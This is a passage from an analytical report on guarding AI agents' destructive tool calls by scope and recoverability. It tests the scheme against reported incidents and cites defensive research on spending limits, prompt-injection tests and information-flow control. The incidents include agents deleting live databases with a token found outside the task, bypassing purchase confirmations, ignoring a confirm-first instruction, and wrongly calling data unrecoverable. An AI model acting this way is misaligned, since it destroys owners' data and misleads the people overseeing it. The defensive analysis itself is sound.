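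The drawback is that one rare effect can force approval for a tool that is nearly always harmless. L3M makes an exception when the agent's permissions limit every effect of a tool in advance. The tool then runs without review, even if nobody can undo its effects. For instance, an agent may push code to a shared server if a person has already named the servers it can push to. Eisenach and colleagues reason that this person approved the tool's reach when setting the limit.

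Confining an agent to one folder limits how many files it can delete, but doesn't make them recoverable. The exception should therefore cover deletion only when the owner has declared everything inside the limit expendable, as with a scratch schema or a folder of files that a program can regenerate. "Run and notify" then seems reasonable in place of "ask", so the agent can clear its scratch tables without interrupting anyone.

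A rule that relaxes control should also specify a safe form of the call. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering a call's class just because it contains no dangerous keyword. That means allowing `DELETE FROM scratch.imports`, with that exact schema and table, rather than any DELETE that doesn't mention `orders`.

### Twelve calls compared

The next table applies the rules to twelve calls. The third column shows the rule each call would get under the original proposal, where DELETE means "run and notify", TRUNCATE means "ask" and DROP means "refuse".

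| Call | Assumed setting | Nearest SQL command and rule | Class | Rule from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one file to the trash | The agent can restore it for 30 days | DELETE: run and notify | S1, R1 | Run and notify |
| Permanently delete one signed contract | No other copy | DELETE: run and notify | S1, R4 | Ask |
| Run `DELETE FROM orders` | PostgreSQL, and only an administrator can reach the backup | DELETE: run and notify | S2, R3 | Ask |
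| Truncate a scratch table | A nightly job can rebuild it at a known cost | TRUNCATE: ask | S2, R2 | Ask |
| Empty a storage bucket | It keeps no earlier versions, and there is no other copy | TRUNCATE: ask | S2, R4 | Refuse |
| Empty a bucket of old reports | The agent can restore every file, and no outsider uses them | TRUNCATE: ask | S2, R1 | Run and notify |
| Purge all of a database's change logs | No copy of the logs, and the last backup is a week old | TRUNCATE: ask | S2, R4 | Refuse |
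| Delete a project folder and everything in it | No backup | DROP: refuse | S3, R4 | Refuse |
| Drop a staging table | The agent can restore a snapshot taken just before | DROP: refuse | S3, R1 | Ask |
| Delete a volume (a rented disk) | Its only backups are on the same volume | DROP: refuse | S3, R4 | Refuse |
| Force-push to a shared Git branch | It removes a colleague's commits, which the colleague may still have | None | S1, R3 | Ask |
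| Shorten a Kafka topic's retention from seven days to four | No other copy of the messages | None | S1, R4 | Ask |

Ten of the calls have a fairly close SQL counterpart, and the two methods give the same result for four of them. The SQL ranking is more lenient for four others (the contract, the unfiltered DELETE, the bucket without versions and the logs) and stricter for two (the recoverable bucket and the staging table). These counts don't measure how often the methods would disagree in practice, because the calls and settings were chosen to cover different cases.

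Each of the lenient results comes from a call that leaves its container in place but is hard or impossible to reverse. The two buckets are the clearest example. An agent could empty either with the same command, and the SQL ranking would give both the same rule. Emptying one of them can be undone only because that bucket keeps versions and the agent has permission to restore them.

The change logs are a less obvious case, because purging them removes no orders and the shop would carry on as usual. But without them, an administrator who restores last week's backup can't replay the week since, so a later DELETE that would have been R3 may be R4. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the tests in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* purged it before each trial, so it could not be used to rebuild the lost rows. An operator should therefore classify the deletion of a log or backup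 by what that log or backup might be needed to recover.

A force-push replaces a branch on a shared Git server with the agent's version, which removes any commits that are only in the server's version from the branch. The agent does this without calling anything named "delete". If nobody else uses the branch and the agent has saved the branch's old position, the call could be R1. If colleagues use the branch, somebody has to find the missing commits and combine them with the new ones.

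Shortening Kafka's retention period can delete messages, though it also looks like an ordinary settings change. By default, Kafka checks for expired data within five minutes and discards messages that are now too old. Changing the setting back doesn't restore them.

The new table also has faults. It requires approval to drop an empty table that the agent created a minute ago, unless the owner has marked the schema as expendable. It also ignores what the items are. Deleting one row could be S1 and R1 whether the row is a test order or a hospital patient's only allergy record, so the operator would have to add a stricter rule for the patient's record.

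### Three published schemes

The three oversight tiers from AWS require approval for any action that is either high risk or irreversible, so in effect an action's worst property determines whether it needs approval. An agent would need approval to permanently delete an unimportant file because the deletion is irreversible, even though the risk is low.

AWS's guidance has no tier for refusal, so emptying the unversioned bucket would lead to a request for approval. It also leaves "medium-risk" and "reversible" for each company to define, so two companies could follow it and disagree about which tier covers deleting a table that only an administrator can restore. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

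*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has a much finer scale, with twelve classes of action:

| Class | Kind of action | Rated reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write internally, such as a case note | Reversible |
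| A6 | Submit or commit internally, such as merging code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 | Delegate or create further agents | Amplifying |

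Deletion has no class of its own. Erasing one case note would presumably count as an internal write (A5), and so might erasing all of them, although A5 is rated "reversible". The scope levels would separate those two calls. They would not help compare a payment with a message to a customer, since neither removes items from a container, but the financial classes handle that comparison well.

The scheme also records six other properties of each agent, including how sensitive its data is, how many people it affects and whether its actions can be reversed without a heavy penalty. These properties can correct a class that misrepresents an agent's risk. For example, a read-only agent looks safe on the scale above, but it carries more risk if it can read every customer's account.

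Each agent has a set of permitted classes and a set of prohibited ones, and an assessor can compare both with the agent's actual credentials. If the documents describe an agent as read-only but its password allows writing, the read-only claim is false. When agents work together, the assessor has to look at their combined action, because the group can do something that no member could do alone. For example, one agent might fetch account details, another prepare a payment and a third submit it.

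The financial scheme also doesn't rely on averages, though it assesses a whole agent. It sets minimum conditions, called floors, and an agent that fails a safety floor cannot receive a profile, however well it performs on average.

Participants at the workshop NIST described identified seven ways to classify tools, without settling on one: by function, access, risk, reliability, form of use, ease of monitoring, and the agent's autonomy. Risk included reversibility, the severity of possible harm, and whether its effects linger. NIST notes that a risk-based classification depends on the conditions in which people use a tool, which fits the two buckets above. Some participants suggested combining several approaches.

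One of NIST's two sample schemes combines three permission levels (read only, constrained write and write) with trusted and untrusted environments. A coding agent in a trusted repository has write permission in a trusted environment, while an agent that browses the web has constrained write permission in an untrusted one. All twelve calls above need some form of write permission, so this grid would barely distinguish them. NIST suggests that others add finer gradations of "write", and the scope levels could provide these for tools that delete.

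## Five accidents checked against the tiers

The twelve calls in that comparison are invented, so real accidents are a harder test. Five accidents between July 2025 and October 2026 drew wide attention. The checks for each are which rule the command's name would have triggered, which rule the table of scope and recovery would have given, and whether a prompt would have shown a person the fact that mattered. The answers depend on the details of each accident, and the published accounts disagree on some of them.

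### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a service that writes and hosts software for its customers. In the summer of 2025, its agent deleted the contents of one customer's database without permission, according to The Information. Press reports at the time also said that the agent had told the customer a rollback was impossible, and that the rollback then worked. Those details rest on the customer's own posts, so they are better treated as unconfirmed.

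### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send a `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, and the live database was gone within nine seconds.

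*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's version of events for Railway, reproduces the same request. Both parties agree that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. Crane says that the token was in a file unrelated to the task and that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab confirms that it gave access to everything in the Railway account.

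Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports instead that the agent found an AWS key. This is probably wrong, because it contradicts both parties' accounts and because the request went to Railway's API, which would not have accepted an AWS key.

The owner and the supplier disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens for a single project, which a customer could restrict further to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

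Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, customers were arriving at rental desks that had no record of them.

Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses a data centre. The company recovered the data two days after the outage, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

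The same deletion would have been easy to undo if made from Railway's website, where the company waited 48 hours before removing a volume and the owner could cancel in the meantime. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that the API call skipped this wait. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups.

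Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for a similar recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a support thread that doesn't mention an agent. The command had destroyed a live business's bookings and financial records. The accepted answer explained that Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a volume. This volume was intact, and Railway couldn't reverse an SQL command inside it unless the customer had set up backups. Railway could therefore restore the whole volume PocketOS had lost, but not the one schema this customer had dropped.

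Customers can now prepare for this more easily. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a new command that restores a PostgreSQL database to a chosen moment, such as 30 minutes ago. It puts the restored data in a separate service and leaves the damaged database unchanged, so choosing the wrong time does no further damage.

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the third case to 28 July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays the developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected a Claude Opus 5 agent directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

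The agent ran the Prisma toolkit's `prisma migrate diff` command, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a scratch database in which it replays the project's past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead.

Prisma explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. It usually creates and deletes this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one. In this case, Prisma cleared the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes.

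The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 sets of comparison settings, and its users and reviews. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared completely because the outdated changes didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and data that survived elsewhere.

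People make this mistake too. A developer with about 800,000 records wrote on Answer Overflow that they changed a connection address when Prisma asked for a shadow database, and later found every table gone.

### Claude Code, September 2026

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the agent "allegedly" deleted the files, and Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

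The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to correct copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete the old copy first.

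The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led into the live project, and the agent's script followed them and deleted the files it found there. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old mirror.

The script needed only ordinary access to the developer's files. It also damaged the project's Git history, which was stored on the same computer, and the developer had no current copy on another server. Reddit users suggested trying file-recovery programs and Windows's own saved copies, but the reports don't describe a successful recovery.

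OpenAI has described a similar mistake by its coding agent, Codex. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the agent had tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that identifies the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This usually happened when the user had given the agent full access and switched off the protections that confine it.

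### The Challenge Sverige, October 2026

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Landymore (2026) summarises the report in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

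TV4, the channel that was to show the series, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the premiere to the following year. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed a human factor, which leaves open whether somebody was using an AI tool at the time. She also said the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survives, but the editors have to cut the season again from the beginning. Landymore's article doesn't identify the command or the credential, so the agent's part in the loss is reported but unconfirmed.

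### The rule each call would have received

The next table applies both methods to the five cases. The classes are based on facts that came out afterwards, so they show the rule a well-informed host would have applied.

| Case | Command or call | Rule from the name | Scope and recovery | Rule from the tier table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not established | Unknown | S2, and R3 if a person had to run the rollback | Ask |
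| PocketOS | `volumeDelete` | Refuse, if the host treats it as a DROP | S3, R4 on the owner's understanding of the backups | Refuse |
| Claude Opus 5 | `prisma migrate diff` | Run | S3, and R3 or R4 depending on the backups | Ask or refuse |
| Claude Code | A script the agent had written | None | S2 or S3, R4 | Refuse |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Not established | Unknown | S2 or S3, R3 | Ask |

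The SQL ranking works well for the PocketOS accident because deleting a volume corresponds to DROP, but the host would have had to infer this from a `curl` command. A simpler rule that matched SQL keywords would have found "delete" in `volumeDelete` and might have let the call run with a notification.

The PocketOS agent had a written rule that, as Crane quotes it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands", with a force-push and a hard reset as examples. Crane and the agent both regarded the deletion as a violation of that rule. Read literally, though, the rule covered only Git, and the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API.

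Prisma's safety check for AI agents had a similar gap. On 17 July, eleven days before the Opus 5 accident, Prisma (2026) announced that the check would also cover `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. The word "loss" makes that option's danger fairly obvious, while `migrate diff` sounds as if it only compares things. Antipov mentions advice to require confirmation for every `prisma migrate` command, along with DROP and TRUNCATE. That rule would have required confirmation for this call, but also for every harmless comparison.

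Removing a dangerous feature may work better than adding it to a list. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. An agent using it can't repeat this mistake, though it could still destroy the data by sending SQL directly.

PocketOS also shows how much a recovery class can depend on the route. The owner had good reason to rate the deletion through the API R4. Railway's disaster backups later made it R3, because only the supplier could restore the data from them. If the volume had been deleted through the website, the owner would have had 48 hours to cancel. The tier table gives "refuse" for the API and "ask" for the website, although both routes remove the same volume.

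The Claude Code accident shows a fault in the tier table's exception for expendable data. Before the script ran, the old mirror looked like a folder that a program could regenerate, so a host could reasonably have rated its deletion S3 and R2, which means "ask". If the developer had declared the mirror expendable, the exception would have relaxed this to "run and notify", and the script would still have destroyed the live project. The exception should therefore also require that nothing inside the expendable area leads out of it. A host can check this by finding each file's real location before deleting it and stopping at the first one outside the folder.

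### Live data that looked disposable

In the PocketOS, Opus 5 and Claude Code accidents, an agent treated live data as disposable. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Prisma is supposed to wipe a shadow database, and the developer had asked for a new mirror. Each action might have been acceptable, or at least much less harmful, on its intended target.

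A host that relies on the agent's description of the target will therefore misclassify the action when that description is wrong. If the agent says it is clearing a scratch database, the host may apply the rule for scratch databases to a live one. The host needs to identify the target independently, for example by checking its address against a list of live systems kept where the agent can't edit it.

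Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces the loss of a live database to an agent that had picked up the database's address from a settings file without looking for it. The agent's Prisma command didn't contain the address, so, as in the Valkey trials, nothing in its text indicated the target. Without the settings file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

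### What a prompt would have shown

If Cursor had displayed the PocketOS call and waited for approval, the user would have seen a URL, a token and a volume ID beginning with `3d2c42fb`. The user couldn't have told from the ID that the volume held live data or its own backups. Someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved the call.

Railway was in a better position to write a useful prompt, because it knew which service was using the volume and where the backups were. Crane suggests a warning that the volume contains production data, and a confirmation that the agent can't complete itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. Typing the name would help only if the name means something to the person and the agent can't supply it. A message to the owner's phone would leave the decision to the owner, but it should also mention the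 backups.

For the Opus 5 call, a prompt could have displayed the live database's address next to `shadow-database-url`. A developer who knew that Prisma wipes whatever is at that address might have noticed the mistake. Others would have seen a comparison command with a long address. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases. Software could compare the two addresses before each run, but this check would miss a live database that had a second address.

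For the Claude Code script, a preview would have been more useful than a confirmation question. A person asked "Delete the old mirror?" would probably have said yes, since the task required it. A preview that listed 55,550 files, when the mirror held 7,332, would have been much harder to approve. Once the script started, there was little time to intervene, because it deleted about 540 files a second.

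In the Swedish case, the missing fact was that the backup didn't work. If nobody at Mastiff knew this, no prompt could have included it. A prompt could show the date of the last successful test restore, and a recent one would have given the person something to rely on.

Approval can also fail when the facts are available. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (a separate working copy of a project). Gaubert then approved the agent's suggestion to "clean up", and the agent removed all 29 active worktrees with `--force`, deleting every uncommitted change. Listing the 29 worktrees and marking those with uncommitted work, instead of describing the plan in general terms, might have prevented the loss.

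### Agents' own reports on recovery

When Crane asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent called the deletion of a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Railway later restored the data, so the agent was wrong to call the deletion irreversible. If the press reports about Replit are right, its agent made the same kind of mistake when it ruled out a rollback.

Both errors happened because an agent's information about recovery comes only from its training, its instructions and the results of its tool calls. It can't detect a supplier's offsite backups unless a tool reports them, and asking it to explain itself gives it no new information. The PocketOS agent could at most have had evidence that the ordinary backups were gone. People also had trouble finding out what was recoverable. Railway's website showed the ordinary backups as unavailable, and more than 30 hours after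 the deletion the company still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data.

Checking can also mislead an agent. In the Claude Code case, Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names even though it no longer held their contents. An agent that checked only the list might have reported that the project was recoverable. To find out whether it was, the agent would have had to restore a file and open it.

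A false report that data is gone can make an owner give up too early or spend days rebuilding records by hand. A false report that data is recoverable is more dangerous before the agent acts, because it can put a permanent deletion in a tier that runs without approval. In either case, the owner should ask the supplier and try a restore in a separate place. The customer who lost a schema on Railway copied the database's files before restarting anything. After Railway ruled out a rollback, the customer was trying to reconstruct the data from the log.

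The agents' reports of the damage itself were more useful. The Opus 5 agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Claude Code told its user to stop and read because it had broken something. Abdelwahab writes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, but these two did not. Both messages came too late to prevent the loss, but a quick warning can still matter when deleted data is recoverable for a limited time. Under Railway's new rule, it would leave the owner nearly the full 48 hours to recover the data.

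### Which accidents become public

The three agents whose commands are known used a supplier's API, a database toolkit and a home-made script. None sent DROP, TRUNCATE or DELETE, so a filter on those SQL commands would not have stopped them. How much data was lost depended heavily on whether a copy existed where the agent couldn't reach it. PocketOS had one without knowing it, while the stock-options project had only an outdated copy or none.

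These five cases can't show how common such accidents are, and they are a biased selection. A company losing its database in nine seconds is newsworthy, but if an agent deletes the wrong folder and somebody restores it from the trash, the owner has little reason to tell anyone. The public cases therefore probably make recovery look rarer than it is.

Some reports are also wrong about the cause. Hacker News users discussed a claim that Claude Code kept destroying a developer's uncommitted work, but the developer later traced the losses to their own tool, which regularly reset the folder to match the version on a server. The disagreement over the Swedish season may turn out to be another such mistake, or a case of a company playing down its use of AI.

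Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for data and AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its list could still lead an investigator to accidents that the press missed. The larger collection offers more variety than these five accidents, but it can't show how often agents cause damage without a count of all the times they ran.

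Harm that leaves the data in place is probably even less likely to become public. If an agent emails one customer's records to another, every file is still where it was, and the company may never find out.

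## Effects the three commands do not describe

The SQL comparison doesn't cover harm that leaves the data in place. The scope levels don't cover it either, since S1, S2 and S3 all describe what a call removes. Other kinds of harm appear only across several calls, each of which looks harmless.

### Disclosure

Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave an AI agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and asked it for a monthly report. The agent was meant to post the report in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team" (Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). On its first run, it posted the report in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel instead. The report included his balance, his savings and his largest expenses. When Mac complained, the agent offered to delete the post (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent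 Posted His Bank*). Deleting it would have restored the channel, but his colleagues would still have known the figures.

A read alone can also disclose information if the text leaves the machine or ends up in a log that other people can open. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review, after reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, which makes the old one useless unless somebody has already used it, but Mac could not replace his bank balance.

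Blast radius, defined as the most that a call could change, also does not measure disclosure. `SELECT * FROM customers` changes no rows, so its blast radius is zero even if it sends a million customers' details to an outside company. For such a call, the host needs to count the records it could disclose as well as those it could change.

Agents may disclose a great deal if nothing stops them. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents revealed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks when the data security company Cyberhaven tested five models. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and a rate from simulated tasks doesn't show how often leaks happen at real companies.

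Adding fields for the data's sensitivity and its recipient could close much of this gap. A host could then let an agent read the product list freely but ask before it sends customer records to anyone outside. The host would have to identify the recipient from the channel's members, since the two names in Mac's case were so similar. A narrower credential would also have worked. All of Mac's agents shared connections, so the one that handled his bank accounts could post to his company's Slack, although it had no need to.

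### Overwriting

UPDATE can destroy as much information as DELETE, but it has no place in the ranking of the three commands. Suppose an agent means to move one customer to Leeds and leaves out the condition:

`UPDATE customers SET city = 'Leeds'`

An UPDATE that sets every customer's city to Leeds overwrites all the other cities in that column. The table still has the same number of rows, so comparing row counts before and after would not detect the loss. People may notice an overwritten column much later than an empty table, perhaps after the last backup with the correct values has expired.

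Some overwrites lose less information than others. If an agent raises every price by €1, somebody can restore the old prices by subtracting €1. If it sets every price to €10, the old prices are gone unless somebody saved them. Rounding can also lose information. A 90% discount, rounded to the cent, turns both €10.01 and €10.04 into €1.00, so nobody can work out the original price from the result.

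This gap is easy to close by treating an overwritten value as data the call removes. Changing the city for selected customers would then be S1 and changing it for all customers would be S2, with the same recovery classes as for deletion. The rule should depend on the effect, because commands that overwrite data are often not called "update". In PostgreSQL, an INSERT with `ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE` can overwrite existing rows, and copying a file can replace another file of the same name.

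### Payments, access and loss of service

A payment removes nothing from a container, so it has no scope level. Its recovery class depends on whether the payee will refund it, but is the same for €5 and €50,000. The host therefore also needs the amount and the payee.

The classification also needs a broad definition of spending. InternetUA describes a user, Annika Benning, who wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it with her refund, and bypassed the usual confirmation step. A rule that covered only charges to a bank card would have missed this purchase. According to PPC Land, Meta's consumer agent Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money, and it pays with a card generated for each transaction. Both rules for asking depend on a call's effect, and neither involves deletion.

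Changes to access rights are often small. Techdirt's *Whoops* (June 2026) relayed a 404 Media report that hackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change each account's email address. In database terms, each change is an UPDATE of one value in one row, and Meta could presumably reverse it. But whoever controls the address can usually reset the password, then read private messages or publish under the owner's name.

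A field that marks changes to access would move such calls into a stricter tier, but the host also needs to ask the right person for confirmation. In this case, the attacker requested the change and would have approved it. The confirmation needs to go to the existing email address because no label on the call can replace an identity check.

An agent can also make a service unavailable without changing any data. In PostgreSQL, `LOCK TABLE orders` takes the same lock as TRUNCATE but removes nothing. If an agent runs it inside a transaction and then waits an hour for a reply, the shop can't look up orders during that time. Afterwards the table is as it was, so the lock counts as reversible under the planning definition, but the shop can't recover the sales it missed.

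Futurism's *Panic Stations* attributes at least two AWS outages in 2025 to mistaken changes by Amazon's AI coding tool, including the deletion of an entire coding environment.

Waghmare and Sufi's R3 covers changes to availability, so their scheme would at least prompt the user before a shutdown. For locks, a time limit seems more useful than a prompt, since few people could judge from a prompt how long a lock will last. PostgreSQL can end a session that sits idle in an open transaction past a set time, which releases the session's locks without anyone having to classify the command.

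### When a recoverable deletion is the failure

Sometimes data has to be permanently deleted, because the law requires it or a user asks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Such requests matter for agents, which collect a lot of personal information. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, notes that users of OpenAI's "dots" agents can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. They can separately ask OpenAI to delete personal information.

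The safeguards that make a deletion restorable are obstacles to an erasure request. Suppose Ana asks the shop to erase her record, and an agent sends `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 1`. An audit trigger would keep a copy of her row, and in Snowflake the row can survive for up to 97 days, which is the longest recovery period plus Fail-safe. The agent might report that it had erased the record, and a query on `customers` would seem to confirm this.

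The tier table makes the problem worse because it lets an agent move Ana's file to the trash with only a notification but requires approval to delete it permanently. An agent that tries to avoid prompts will therefore move the file to the trash, which does not meet her request.

No label on the DELETE can fix this, because the same command is right for one task and inadequate for another. The host has to know that the task requires permanent erasure, and then check every place that could hold a copy. A company could still guard against mistakes by keeping the data restorable for a few days, if the rules that apply to it allow the delay, and then having a person approve the final purge. It would also need a list of erased customer numbers, so that it could erase Ana's row again if restoring an old backup brought it back.

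### Thousands of small deletions

An agent that moves one email to the trash makes an S1, R1 call, which the tier table allows with a notification. If the agent does this 10,000 times, the same rule applies to each call, and the owner receives 10,000 notifications, which are probably no more useful than none.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails in bulk. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the long task had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The software compressed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

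A running total can catch this if the host keeps it outside the model's conversation. *RATION* keeps such totals for each task. Besides the limits it takes from the user's request, it uses earlier harmless runs of similar tasks to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number that write or execute something, and the amount of text processed. It normally sets each threshold so that 95% of those runs stayed within it. These thresholds can help with requests that don't state a number, such as "clean up the test orders".

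The thresholds are soft, however. When a call would exceed one, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. A threshold that starts at 20 write calls reaches about 13,137 after 16 prompts (20 × 1.5¹⁶), so an agent that dismissed every prompt could still delete the 10,000 emails. The paper suggests that operators could send these cases to the user instead, which seems better for deletions.

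Experiments on *RATION* show what totals can add. One test used AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task as researchers switched on more controls.

| Controls in use | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
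| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| The same, plus user's totals across calls | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| The same, plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| The same, plus thresholds from earlier runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The user's own totals more than halved the remaining attacks with no apparent downside. The thresholds from earlier runs stopped most of the rest, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. On a second set of tasks, about telecom services, those thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks.

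Another test is closer to an accident than the attacks are. When a web page that the user had requested was missing, unprotected agents went beyond the request in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses that nobody had mentioned, while agents with *RATION* never did.

Parallel calls can exceed a budget even when the host keeps a running total. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they cost €1,600. *RATION* updates its totals after a call has run, so a host that copied this rule and checked both bookings at the same moment could approve both. A safer host would reserve each amount when it approves the call and release it if the call fails.

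A total also has to carry over between sessions. Otherwise, an agent that runs hourly can delete 20 emails an hour, or 480 a day, without reaching a limit of 21 per session. Several agents working on the same mailbox could also exceed the limit together while each stays below it. A daily total for the mailbox that counts every agent's deletions covers both cases.

### A harmless read followed by a harmless send

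*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to somebody outside the organisation. Reading the certificate and emailing notes may each be part of the agent's job, but this sequence of actions leaks private data. A running total doesn't help, because the leak takes only one read and one email.

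*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) calls such cases "session-level action risks", which are actions that seem reasonable in isolation but shouldn't go ahead given what has happened in the session. They can also occur inside an organisation, for example when an agent writes a contact's phone number into calendar notes.

Yu and colleagues prove that judging the email without the relevant history has an unavoidable cost. Suppose a fraction p of the tasks end in an email that leaks private data, while the rest end in a harmless one, and the gate sees the same evidence in both cases. It then has to let both kinds through at the same rate, q. The chance that a task ends in a leak is p × q. To keep that chance at or below a limit α, the gate needs q ≤ α/p, so it must stop at least this share of the harmless emails:

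1 − α/p

If the gate can't distinguish emails that would leak something from harmless ones, 20% of the emails would leak, and the company accepts leaks in 2% of tasks, then the gate has to stop at least 90% of the harmless emails (1 − 0.02/0.20). Finer email classes don't change this unless they let the gate distinguish the two kinds. Asking a person has the same weakness if the prompt shows only the email, since the person may not know that a number in it came from a private file.

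Information-flow control fits this problem. It tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. *SPA* (2026) describes two versions for agents. FIDES combines the labels of everything the model has read so far into a single label. Once the agent has read the certificate, that label becomes confidential, and FIDES blocks emails to outsiders. CaMeL labels individual values with their origin and the people who may receive them, so it could block an email containing the certificate number and allow one containing the lunch menu.

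A single label for the whole session can make an agent useless. If reading one confidential file blocks all outside email for the rest of the session, the agent can't send even harmless content, such as a lunch menu. *APPA* (2026) describes this as a general problem with labels that can only become stricter, and proposes ways for the agent to recover, such as inspecting untrusted data in a separate, confined part of the task.

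Labels on individual values avoid that problem but are hard to maintain once data has passed through a language model. Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that a model can reword information, let it influence a decision without repeating it, or store it in memory and use it in a later session. An agent that has read about a planned merger might cancel a meeting with a rival bidder, which could reveal the merger without repeating any text from the original file.

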